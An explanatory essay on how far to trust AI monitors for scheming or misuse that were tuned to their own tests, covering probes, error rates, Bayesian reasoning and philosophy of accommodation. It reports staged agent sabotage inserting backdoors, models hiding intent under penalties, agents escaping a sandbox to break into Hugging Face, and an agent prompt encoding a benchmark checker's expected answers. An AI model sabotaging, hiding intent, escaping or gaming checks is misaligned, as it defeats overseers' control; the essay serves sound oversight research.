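# How far to trust an AI monitor that was tuned to pass its test

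## Monitors, their tests, and how one is tuned to the other

An AI monitor is a program that examines another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and judges whether that system is misbehaving. The monitor is often a language model itself. The AI it examines is called the watched system, and the monitor's judgement on one case is called a verdict. A verdict is either an alarm, which reports misbehaviour, or an all-clear, which reports none. Developers use monitors because they cannot rely on training alone to make a model behave, and because people could not read everything a heavily used model writes.

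Someone who builds a monitor usually tests it and adjusts it until it scores well. Often the same test is then the reason given for trusting the monitor. Whether one test can serve both purposes depends on what kind of program the monitor is, what the test measured, and how the builder used the test.

### What monitors read and what they look for

The easiest monitor to build is a language model with a prompt, which is how *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor. The paper's monitors look for scheming, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Each monitor reads a transcript of the agent's work, writes out some reasoning, and then rates how suspicious the transcript is with a whole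 number from 1 to 10. When these monitors caught something, their reasoning often cited helper functions that the task did not need, or a mismatch between what the agent had told the user and what it had done with its tools.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half tried to get a model to give information about making biological weapons, and the other half were harmless. Here the danger comes from the user, and the monitor looks for requests that the watched system should not fulfill. A separate classifier has to run on every exchange, and one such filter added roughly 25% to the cost of running the model it guarded.

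Probes avoid most of that cost by reusing work that the watched system has already done. As a language model reads a text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations. For the plainest probe, a linear one, training finds a weight for each position in the list. The score of a text with n tokens is then

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where xⱼ is the list for token j and w·xⱼ is its weighted sum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built more elaborate probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They report accuracy comparable to that of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

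Companies use several of these monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, people. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets the probes to flag generously, accepting some false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of what the probes don't flag to further review, in case they missed something. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

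Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. Storf and colleagues still left out the chain of thought, arguing that written reasoning may not match what drives the behaviour and that future models may not write reasoning that people can read.

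### From labelled cases to two error rates

Testing a monitor requires cases whose correct label is already known. Few such cases of scheming exist because current models seldom scheme unprompted, so Storf and colleagues staged them. They gave agents an ordinary job in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), such as adding a storage bucket to a cloud configuration. Some agents also got a secret second job, such as inserting a backdoor with administrator rights. The researchers deleted the secret instruction from the transcript and ran automatic checks on whether the sabotage had worked. They labelled successful sabotage as misbehaviour and runs without a secret job as harmless. They discarded the runs in which an agent failed at its secret job, about 49% of those with such a job. A monitor's score on the resulting 7,500 transcripts therefore reflects how well it detects only sabotage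 that succeeded.

The monitor then gives its verdict on every case, and the tester counts the mistakes. Two fractions sum them up, the same two that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, use to compare monitors:

- miss rate = misbehaviour passed as harmless ÷ all misbehaviour in the test
- false-alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases in the test

Each fraction is calculated from only one half of the test, so neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of misbehaviour among the cases the monitor sees. The base rate was 50% in the staged transcripts because the researchers balanced the set, but they expect scheming to be rare in real use.

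A false-alarm rate also means little until one knows what counts as one case. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an agent may give its monitor many occasions to raise an alarm within a single task. Suppose a harmless task contains ten such occasions and the monitor wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm during the task is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

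### Five ways to tune a monitor to its test

Optimising a monitor against a test means training, selecting, prompting or calibrating it to score well on that test. These are ordinary engineering techniques, but they become a problem when the scores that guide the work come from the same test that people will later cite. Storf et al. and Kramár et al. both avoided this problem by tuning on one set of cases and reporting results on another.

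The mildest way to tune a monitor to its test is to train several candidates and keep the one that scores best on the test. A probe's training starts from random numbers, so the same procedure yields a somewhat different probe each time. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set, a batch of cases reserved for such choices. They also checked which start did best on the test itself, and it often did much better there than the one they had kept. A team that chose on the test would have published that better figure, and some of the advantage could well have been luck with those particular cases.

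**Setting the alarm threshold.** Many monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the errors on their validation cases. False alarms on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on innocent questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2.

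A threshold that suits one batch of cases may not suit the next. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. One probe in that experiment scored a dangerous attempt above a safe one about 92% of the time, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a dangerous attempt. (Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and labels the result as short of support.) Small errors in the false-alarm rate can also add work for reviewers. *ConformalGuard* (2026) warns that a tuned threshold can overfit the cases used to set it, and gives the example of an email filter with an intended false-alarm rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, analysts get 750 legitimate messages a day to review instead of 500.

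Storf and colleagues searched for a good monitor prompt by scoring every combination of 15 prompts and three language models, then refining the best by hand. In each round they studied the transcripts the monitor had got wrong, borrowed reasoning from other monitors that had got them right, wrote five new versions of the prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. They stopped after three rounds because fixing some errors was by then causing others. They also tried automatic optimisers, including GEPA, in which a second language model diagnoses the errors and rewrites the prompt. Each round of tuning, whether manual or automatic, can add a little more information about the particular test cases to the monitor. Kramár and colleagues did the equivalent for probes, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and improves programs, to search for new probe designs that would minimise a weighted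 error rate.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) built a pool of labelled cases for training a monitor and reserved a random 20% of each category as the test. Keeping the test cases out of training meets the usual standards of machine learning, but both sets came from the same process. The researchers kept only monitor reports that followed a required format and quoted their evidence word for word, so any regularities left by this filter appear in both sets. A monitor can learn those regularities and score well by using them, even if misbehaviour elsewhere does not share them. Cunningham and colleagues used test prompts that differed somewhat more from their training data. They disguised about 4,000 harmful test prompts with techniques such as ciphers or foreign languages, some of which had appeared in training and some of which were new. Another 2,500 test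 prompts came from people who had tried to break through the safeguards of a different model.

**Training on the test items themselves.** A program that stored every test transcript with its label would have miss and false-alarm rates of zero on the test, but it would be useless on anything new. Builders can come close to this without meaning to. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA, which searches for better prompts, to rewrite the instructions of an agent (not a monitor) that worked on a benchmark of computer tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It came to include lessons filed under the names of individual tasks, one of which gave the exact folder path and web-server response that the benchmark's checker expected. A monitor's prompt could fill up with details specific to its test transcripts in the same way.

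The order from mild to strong is only rough. For example, a threshold on a ten-point scale has nine useful positions, which is fewer options than 100 random starts provide. Even heavy tuning doesn't prove that a monitor is bad. A monitor is overfitted if it does well on the test its builder tuned it to but markedly worse on other cases of the kind it is meant to catch. Some tuned monitors are overfitted and others have become good, but their scores on the tuned test look the same. A fresh test, made of labelled cases that played no part in building, choosing or calibrating the monitor, could tell them apart.

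Outsiders may not know whether a monitor was tuned to the incident used to test it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of agents that had escaped their sandbox and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the strengthened monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face. How much we can infer from this result about the next incident depends partly on whether the builders had this one in mind while they improved the monitors.

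### One monitor, two verdicts

Suppose a company tests a monitor on 1,000 cases of misbehaviour and 1,000 harmless ones. The monitor misses 50 of the bad cases and flags 20 of the harmless ones, which gives a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The company then uses it on traffic in which 1 case in 100 is misbehaviour. (Nobody would know the base rate that precisely, but a definite figure makes the reasoning easier to follow.) The monitor flags one transcript and clears the next. The person who must act on these verdicts then learns that the builder had optimised the monitor against that same test.

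Developers can also do the reverse, leaving the monitor as it is and training the watched system until it sets off few alarms. This also makes the monitor's verdicts less reliable, because the training rewards well-hidden misbehaviour as well as good behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models penalised for "bad thoughts" mostly went on misbehaving and hid their intent. In the running example, nobody has trained the watched system this way, so if the monitor turns out worse than its score, the reason lies in how the builder made and tested it.

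The person with the two transcripts wants to know whether the test result still shows that the monitor is reliable and, if it doesn't, how far to trust the alarm and the all-clear.

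## What an alarm and an all-clear are worth as evidence

Suppose for now that the test result is accurate, so the monitor misses 5% of misbehaviour and flags 2% of harmless cases. These rates give the probability of a verdict when we already know what the watched system did. The person holding the two transcripts knows the verdicts and wants the probability that the system misbehaved in each case. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, converts the first kind of probability into the second.

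### From error rates to a probability

Write M for misbehaviour, H for a harmless case and V for the verdict, and read the upright bar as "given". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility once the verdict is in:

P(M | V) = P(V | M) × P(M) ÷ P(V)

P(H | V) = P(V | H) × P(H) ÷ P(V)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(V), the overall chance of that verdict:

P(M | V) ÷ P(H | V) = [P(M) ÷ P(H)] × [P(V | M) ÷ P(V | H)]

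The left side is the odds of misbehaviour after the verdict, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the verdict is if the system misbehaved than if it did not. For the two verdicts a monitor can give, it works out as follows:

- likelihood ratio of an alarm = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate
- likelihood ratio of an all-clear = miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

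In the running example, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5 for an alarm and 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.051, for an all-clear. A base rate of 1% means the odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 99. An alarm raises the odds to 47.5 to 99, a probability of about 32%, and an all-clear lowers the probability to about 0.05%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 950 of them along with 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. So 950 of its 2,930 alarms are right, and 50 of its 97,070 all-clears are wrong.

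Doctors read diagnostic tests in the same way. In *Diagnostic tests 4*, Deeks and Altman (2004) mention a rule of thumb that likelihood ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are strong evidence in most circumstances. The monitor's alarm and all-clear both meet that standard. They also note that each possible test result has its own ratio, so reducing a graded result to yes or no can lose information. For a monitor that scores transcripts from 1 to 10, a score of 10 may be much stronger evidence than a score that only just triggers the alarm.

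A good monitor's alarms are wrong two times in three here only because misbehaviour is rarer than it was on the test. Half the test cases were misbehaviour, and 950 of the monitor's 970 alarms (98%) were right. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works through a similar case with an imaginary detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right, but if only 1% are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are right. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, since a sound monitor also produces one when misbehaviour is rare.

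Some benchmarks now take the base rate into account. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, counts a monitor as informative only if it misses at most 25% of those actions and if at least 70% of its alarms would be right at a base rate of 8%. A monitor exactly at those limits has an alarm ratio of about 27, and at a base rate of 1% only about 21% of its alarms would be right. The 8% is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which the researchers used as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave.

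### Adding doubt about the monitor

Now the person learns that the builder tuned the monitor to its test. Suppose this leaves a 50% chance that the monitor is overfitted, and that an overfitted monitor would miss 60% of misbehaviour in use while still flagging only 2% of harmless cases. The 50% is only an assumption, and a fair figure depends on what a tuned test score can show. Averaged over the two kinds of monitor, the miss rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%, and the false-alarm rate stays at 2%.

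The alarm's ratio falls to 0.675 ÷ 0.02 = 33.75, which lowers the probability of misbehaviour after an alarm from 32% to 25%. The all-clear's ratio rises to 0.325 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.33, which raises the probability of misbehaviour after an all-clear more than sixfold, from 0.05% to 0.33%. The alarm therefore keeps most of its value as evidence, but the all-clear no longer counts as strong evidence by the doctors' rule of thumb.

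The doubt adds 27.5 percentage points to the miss rate, which weakens an all-clear much more than an alarm. An alarm depends on the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches, which falls from 95% to 67.5%, a loss of less than a third. An all-clear depends on the share that it misses, which rises from 5% to 32.5%, more than six times as high. Much smaller doubts also affect the all-clear more. With only a 10% chance of overfitting, the risk after an alarm is still 31%, but the risk after an all-clear doubles.

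Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the same effect in scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An all-clear is also a report of very low risk that assumes the monitor works.

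More uncertainty tends to push an estimate up when it is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and his co-authors accept that for estimates in general, more uncertainty could just as well lower them. They also accept that the correction is tiny in absolute terms and matters only when the stakes are high. The same goes for the monitor. Going from 0.05% to 0.33% means fewer than 3 more bad transcripts in every 1,000 it clears. That may not matter if the worst of them wastes some computing time, but it matters a good deal if one could contain a backdoor with administrator rights.

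Tuning could also have hidden false alarms. Suppose an overfitted monitor would still miss only 5% of misbehaviour but would flag 20% of harmless cases, making the average false-alarm rate 11%. An alarm would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.11, or about 8.6, and would raise the probability of misbehaviour to about 8%. The value of an all-clear as evidence would barely change. The table also includes a monitor that might have both faults.

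| What the person believes about the monitor | Misbehaviour after an alarm | Misbehaviour after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Its test rates hold in use | 32% | 0.05% |
| 50% chance that it misses 60% of misbehaviour | 25% | 0.33% |
| 50% chance that it flags 20% of harmless cases | 8% | 0.06% |
| 50% chance that it does both | 6% | 0.37% |

The right discount therefore depends on which error the tuning hid, and how the builder tuned the monitor gives some indication of that. If the builder chose the threshold to keep false alarms rare on the test cases, they may well be more common in use than in the test, as they were in Gao's experiments. A monitor trained on a narrow set of staged sabotage is perhaps more likely to miss other kinds.

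Hidden misses are usually harder to notice than hidden false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. A monitor that flags 20% of the harmless transcripts produces 19,800 false alarms where its builder expected 1,980, and the reviewers will notice. A monitor that misses 60% of the misbehaviour produces about 400 true alarms and 1,980 false ones. A sound monitor would produce nearly the same numbers if only 0.42% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour. Reviewers who checked every alarm but no all-clears could not tell these two situations apart, and might conclude that the watched system behaves better than expected.

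Statistical correction doesn't get around this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) deals with language models that grade other models' answers, and gives a way to correct the raw results for the grader's known error rates. The same idea applied to a monitor gives

estimated base rate = (share of cases flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The overfitted monitor with many misses flags 2.38% of the traffic. Putting the tuned test's 5% miss rate and 2% false-alarm rate into the formula gives a base rate of about 0.4%, less than half the true one. The correction needs error rates from human-labelled cases, and any inaccuracy in those rates makes the corrected estimate less accurate.

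### Ten all-clears from the same monitor

Ten all-clears would be very reassuring, despite doubt about each one, if the monitor's verdicts were independent. Suppose an agent performs ten acts, all of them misbehaviour. At the average miss rate of 0.325 per act, the chance that the monitor clears all ten would then be 0.325¹⁰, or about 1 in 76,000.

The calculation is wrong because the same monitor gives all ten verdicts, and it is either sound for all of them or overfitted for all of them. The chance of ten misses therefore has to be worked out for each case before averaging. If the monitor is sound, the chance is 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion. If it is overfitted, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each case has a probability of 50%, so the overall chance of ten misses is about 0.3%, some 230 times the figure from independent draws.

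Ten all-clears are still some evidence that the agent behaved well. If there was a 1% chance that it misbehaved in all ten acts and a 99% chance that it misbehaved in none, the all-clears lower the first chance to about 1 in 27,000. The mistaken calculation gives 1 in 6 million.

Even the 0.3% is optimistic if the ten acts are alike, because it assumes that an overfitted monitor has an independent 40% chance of catching each one. A monitor that has never learned to recognise a certain kind of backdoor will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, all ten verdicts always agree, and the chance of ten all-clears is 32.5%, the same as for one.

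There is some evidence that language models' errors do cluster in this way. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models repeatedly choose the better of two answers and took the majority vote. For Qwen3 models, the errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 on one dataset, where 1 would mean that the votes were always right or wrong together. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions that treated the votes as independent were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, and allowing for the correlation cut the error to less than 1 point. These were repeated votes on the same question, so the results bear most directly on running a monitor several times on one transcript, and they don't measure how errors cluster over ten different acts.

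Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied the general problem, which they describe as a hidden failure state that affects every measurement at once. One of their examples is a computer program that tests whether a number is prime. Each run wrongly accepts a non-prime with a probability of at most 1/4, so k runs should all fail with a probability of at most 1/4ᵏ. But there is also a tiny chance, p, that a memory error has altered the program so that it accepts everything. The probability of a wrong acceptance is then

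(1/4)ᵏ × (1 − p) + p

which never falls below p, however many runs there are. Over a month, a stray memory error is about 2⁸⁰ times more probable than the failure rate that cryptographers aim for. The monitor's case is milder in one way, because an overfitted monitor that catches 40% of misbehaviour isn't completely broken. In another way it is far worse, because here the hidden failure has a probability of 50%. If the overfitted monitor were entirely blind to what the agent was doing, no number of all-clears could push the chance of missing everything below one half.

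Repeated agreement can even weaken a conclusion. Gunn and colleagues also consider police line-ups, using experimental data on how often witnesses pick out guilty and innocent suspects. They assume even odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up is so biased that 90% of witnesses will choose the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the witnesses are unanimous, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, and it starts to fall after the third witness because further agreement makes it more likely that the line-up is biased.

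### What a report shows about its source

The line-up example shows that a verdict is evidence about the monitor as well as about the transcript. Philosophers who apply probability theory to evidence have built models of this. The best known is in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) treats the subject at length. Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either fully reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomiser whose reports are unrelated to the truth.

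Let h be the probability of a hypothesis before the report, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a randomiser reports that the hypothesis is true. When the source reports directly on the hypothesis, a positive report has these effects:

- new probability of the hypothesis = h × (r + a(1 − r)) ÷ (hr + a(1 − r))
- new probability that the source is reliable = hr ÷ (hr + a(1 − r))

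By the second formula, a positive report raises trust in the source if h is greater than a and lowers it if h is smaller. An implausible report counts against its source because a reliable source would seldom have made it. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the source has an even chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive report half the time. A positive report then cuts trust in the source from 50% to about 2% and raises the probability of the hypothesis only to about 3%.

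People seem to reason roughly like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 people rated the reliability of various speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim the speaker had made. Expected claims, such as that someone with a severe cough should drink plenty, raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points. Unexpected ones, such as that valium is among the best remedies, lowered them by 1.12. In a companion experiment, hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker made people believe it less than before. That doesn't fit the model, since a randomiser's report shouldn't change belief. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the model with a rival by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which reliability can lie anywhere between always right and always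 wrong, so a report from a bad enough source is evidence for the opposite.

The randomiser is also a poor model of an overfitted monitor because it draws a new answer each time, while the monitor's errors will tend to recur on similar cases. Bovens and Hartmann found that two positive reports from one instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two independent instruments. In one of their examples, the hypothesis ends up 80% probable with one instrument and 77% probable with two. Each instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random only 20% of the time, so two positive reports from the same instrument are a fairly good sign that it works. This reasoning depends on the randomiser drawing a new answer for each report. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*,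 objects that an unreliable source may instead be systematically biased, and shows that the usual preference for varied evidence returns once the model allows for such bias. An overfitted monitor looks more like Claveau's biased source, since its errors come from what it did or didn't learn.

For a monitor, it is therefore better to keep the basic idea and drop the randomiser. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a partly reliable source by two numbers, its chance of a positive report when the claim is true and its chance when the claim is false. For a monitor, the first is one minus the miss rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. In the running example, the monitor has a 50% chance of being the sound version rather than the overfitted one. If the overfitted version flags 20% of harmless cases, a single alarm cuts that chance to about 12%, much as the implausible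 report did, because most alarms come from the overfitted version. If the overfitted version instead misses 60% of misbehaviour, an alarm raises the chance to about 55%, because the sound version raises more alarms.

An all-clear gives almost no information about whether a monitor is missing things. Nearly every all-clear is for a harmless transcript, which a sound monitor and an overfitted one treat the same way. A single all-clear therefore lowers the chance that the monitor is sound only from 50% to 49.9%.

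## Whether success on a test the monitor was built to pass shows anything

The last section assumed that learning about the tuning leaves a 50% chance that the monitor is overfitted. A fair figure depends on how much a good score still shows when the builder worked to get it. There is a short argument that it shows nothing:

1. The ground for trusting the monitor is that it passed the test.
2. Its builder optimised it to pass that test.
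3. A monitor optimised in this way would have passed whether or not it works in use.
4. A result that would have come out the same either way supports neither possibility.

If all four premises are true, the person with the two transcripts should ignore the 5% miss rate and the 2% false-alarm rate and go back to whatever they thought of the monitor before they heard those figures. (To pass, from here on, is to score at least that well, and a monitor is reliable if it does about as well in use.)

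Premise 1 holds for someone who knows only the score, but a builder usually knows more. In 1921, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought that people who propose a scientific hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some earlier reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, strengthens the hypothesis. A builder may likewise have had good reasons to expect a certain kind of probe to work. The argument is only about the score, so it doesn't address those reasons.

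Whether premise 2 is true is a question of fact, and often of degree. It is false of the results that Storf and Kramár and their colleagues reported, because those came from separate test cases. Training sets, old versions of the prompt and evaluation logs can all show which cases the builder used, at least to someone with access to them. This makes a monitor's history less private than a theorist's hopes and intentions. Some philosophers dislike making a theory's standing depend on how someone came up with it, because it then seems to depend on those hopes and intentions.

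Premise 4 follows from the law of likelihood, which holds that a result favours one hypothesis over another only if the first makes the result more probable. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) objects that this makes support too easy to find. If a coin is tossed k times, the hypothesis that it is fair gives the exact sequence of results a probability of (1/2)ᵏ. The hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce that sequence gives it a probability of 1. A monitor that stores every test transcript with its label gets a perfect score in the same way. But this misleads us only if we ignore how the hypothesis or the monitor was produced. If we describe the evidence as "a monitor built in this way passed", the tuning affects both probabilities and premise 4 is sound. The argument then depends on whether the two probabilities are equal, as premise 3 claims.

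### What "whether or not it works" can mean

The philosopher Ronald Giere made nearly the same argument about scientific models in 1984. He argued that facts used to build a model had no chance of refuting it, so the model's fit with those facts is no evidence that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion the null support thesis.

Colin Howson's reply starts from an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, finds that 300 are black, and concludes that between 27% and 33% of the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, yet the draws support it very well. The null support thesis also has odd consequences for monitors. Suppose a monitor does well on a fresh test and its builder then uses those cases to fix one remaining kind of error. According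 to the thesis, the improved version would get no support from the test, while the worse version would keep all its support.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo traces Giere's mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that a model built from the data would have fitted "no matter what". This can mean no matter what the data were, or no matter whether the model is true. Mayo's example is a teacher who works out the average test score of a class. The stated average would have fitted the scores whatever they were, but a false average would not have fitted them. Premise 3 has the same ambiguity. A determined builder may well have been sure to end up with some monitor that passed, whatever cases the test contained, but the score is worthless only if an unreliable monitor was just as likely to pass.

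In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) defines a hypothesis as passing a severe test if the data fit it and would very probably have fitted it worse had it been false. When the data also helped to build the hypothesis, Mayo asks how often that way of building hypotheses would produce a false one that fits.

Part of that paper answers *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), in which Hitchcock and Sober doubt that severity can separate good uses of data from bad ones. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 cm and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 cm wide. Nobody thinks she has done anything wrong. But if we ask whether she would have arrived at some width that fitted her reading, the answer is always yes, and her measurement looks worthless. If we ask whether this particular width would have fitted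 the reading had it been false, Marsha passes, but so does someone who has searched a pile of data for a match, because the question ignores the searching. Mayo replies that we should instead ask how often Marsha's procedure leads to a false width. It rarely does, since she would have reported about 200 cm for a desk 200 cm wide.

How much a passing score shows depends on how often the builder's method produces a monitor that passes the test and then fails in use. If the test cases were picked without regard to the monitor, one that really misses 60% of misbehaviour would almost never miss as few as 50 cases out of 1,000. Anyone who forgets about the tuning will therefore think that such a score almost proves the monitor is good. But if the builder threw away every version that missed more than 50, nobody would ever have seen a worse score.

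The usual margins of error have the same weakness. If the test cases had been drawn at random after the builder finished the monitor, 50 misses in 1,000 would imply a true miss rate of roughly 3.6% to 6.4% on cases of that kind, with 95% confidence. Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting* that such standard results do not hold when a model is evaluated on its training data.

Searching through data can also be sound. Police who run a DNA sample from a crime scene through a database are looking for a match, and Mayo counts this as a reliable way to use data twice. Suppose the database holds a million people and an innocent person matches with a probability of one in a billion. The chance of any false match is then about 0.1%. If the probability were one in 10,000, the search would turn up about 100 false matches, so a match would be very weak evidence. The police search the same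 number of people in both cases, but a false match is likely only in the second.

### A student and a thermometer

A student who gets the exam questions a week early can memorise the 40 answers. A perfect mark is then weak evidence that the student understands the course, because memorising alone would have earned it. Premise 3 is close to true here, because the student can remember each answer separately and doesn't have to work out what the answers have in common.

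Neural networks can do this too. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, recall Paul Churchland's example of a network that learns to tell underwater rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can memorize each training echo and then misclassify new ones. A smaller network can learn the same echoes only by finding a general pattern.

Seeing the questions early does no harm if the exam covers everything that matters. A child who knows the test will cover the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 and memorises all 144 answers has learnt the tables. A monitor's test doesn't cover everything that matters, because people use the monitor on transcripts that weren't in the test.

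A thermometer shows another way fitting can be harmless. To calibrate a simple one, its maker marks the height of the liquid in melting ice as 0°C and in boiling water as 100°C, and divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. The thermometer will then be right at both points whatever liquid is inside, so checking it there shows nothing. A mercury thermometer is still accurate at 50°C because mercury expands almost evenly as it warms. Water expands much less evenly, so a water thermometer calibrated the same way would read about 28 at 50°C (ignoring the expansion of the glass). Both thermometers are right at the reference points, and we trust the mercury one between them because we know how mercury expands.

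John Worrall, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks scientific theories work like this in general. A theory often leaves some quantity open, and scientists use data to fill it in. For example, a physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of light and dark bands a sodium lamp produces, but only by assuming that light is a wave. Worrall thinks the bands support the completed theory only if something else already supports that assumption. Likewise, the two reference points show where the thermometer's marks belong only if the liquid expands evenly.

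Suppose the maker instead tunes the thermometer to get the best overall fit at 20 known temperatures, and can adjust only the position of zero and the size of a degree. The readings can be close at all 20 only if the liquid expands fairly evenly. A water thermometer would fail however its maker set it. A close fit is therefore strong evidence that the liquid expands fairly evenly, even though all 20 temperatures were used in the tuning.

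A monitor whose builder adjusted only the alarm threshold, using 2,000 labelled cases, is like the thermometer with 20 reference points. The threshold is a single number and can't store 2,000 labels, so a good result shows that the monitor's scores separate misbehaviour from harmless behaviour in cases of that kind. A monitor is more like the student if its builder fine-tuned it on those cases or revised a long prompt many times against them.

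We know how mercury behaves between a thermometer's reference points, but even for the first monitor, there is no comparable law about how misbehaviour in use resembles misbehaviour in a test. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (Mayo, 2025) reports a discussion in which the philosopher Ben Jantzen observed that there is little reason to think benchmark data represent the systems to which people will apply a model. A new test made in the same way as the old one would not settle that worry.

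### Why prediction usually counts for more

Philosophers call a theory's fit with data accommodation if the theory was built to fit the data, and prediction if the data played no part in building it. A monitor's score on the test it was tuned to pass counts as accommodation, and its score on a fresh test counts as prediction. William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed in the nineteenth century about whether the difference matters. Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance and so must be true, while Mill called successful predictions "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar".

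Many philosophers now hold a view between these two, known as weak predictivism. They think a successful prediction is a sign of some other good feature of the theory, but they disagree about which feature.

Patrick Maher argues that successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. Suppose one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and guesses that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person much more about the last toss, because the probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by chance is less than one in 10²⁹, so a reliable method seems far more likely. But Douglas and Magnus mention Eric Barnes's reply that if enough people had tried to predict the tosses, one of them would have succeeded by luck, so that person's success would be weaker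 evidence of a reliable method. The same doubt applies when a builder runs a great many monitors on a fresh test and reports the best one.

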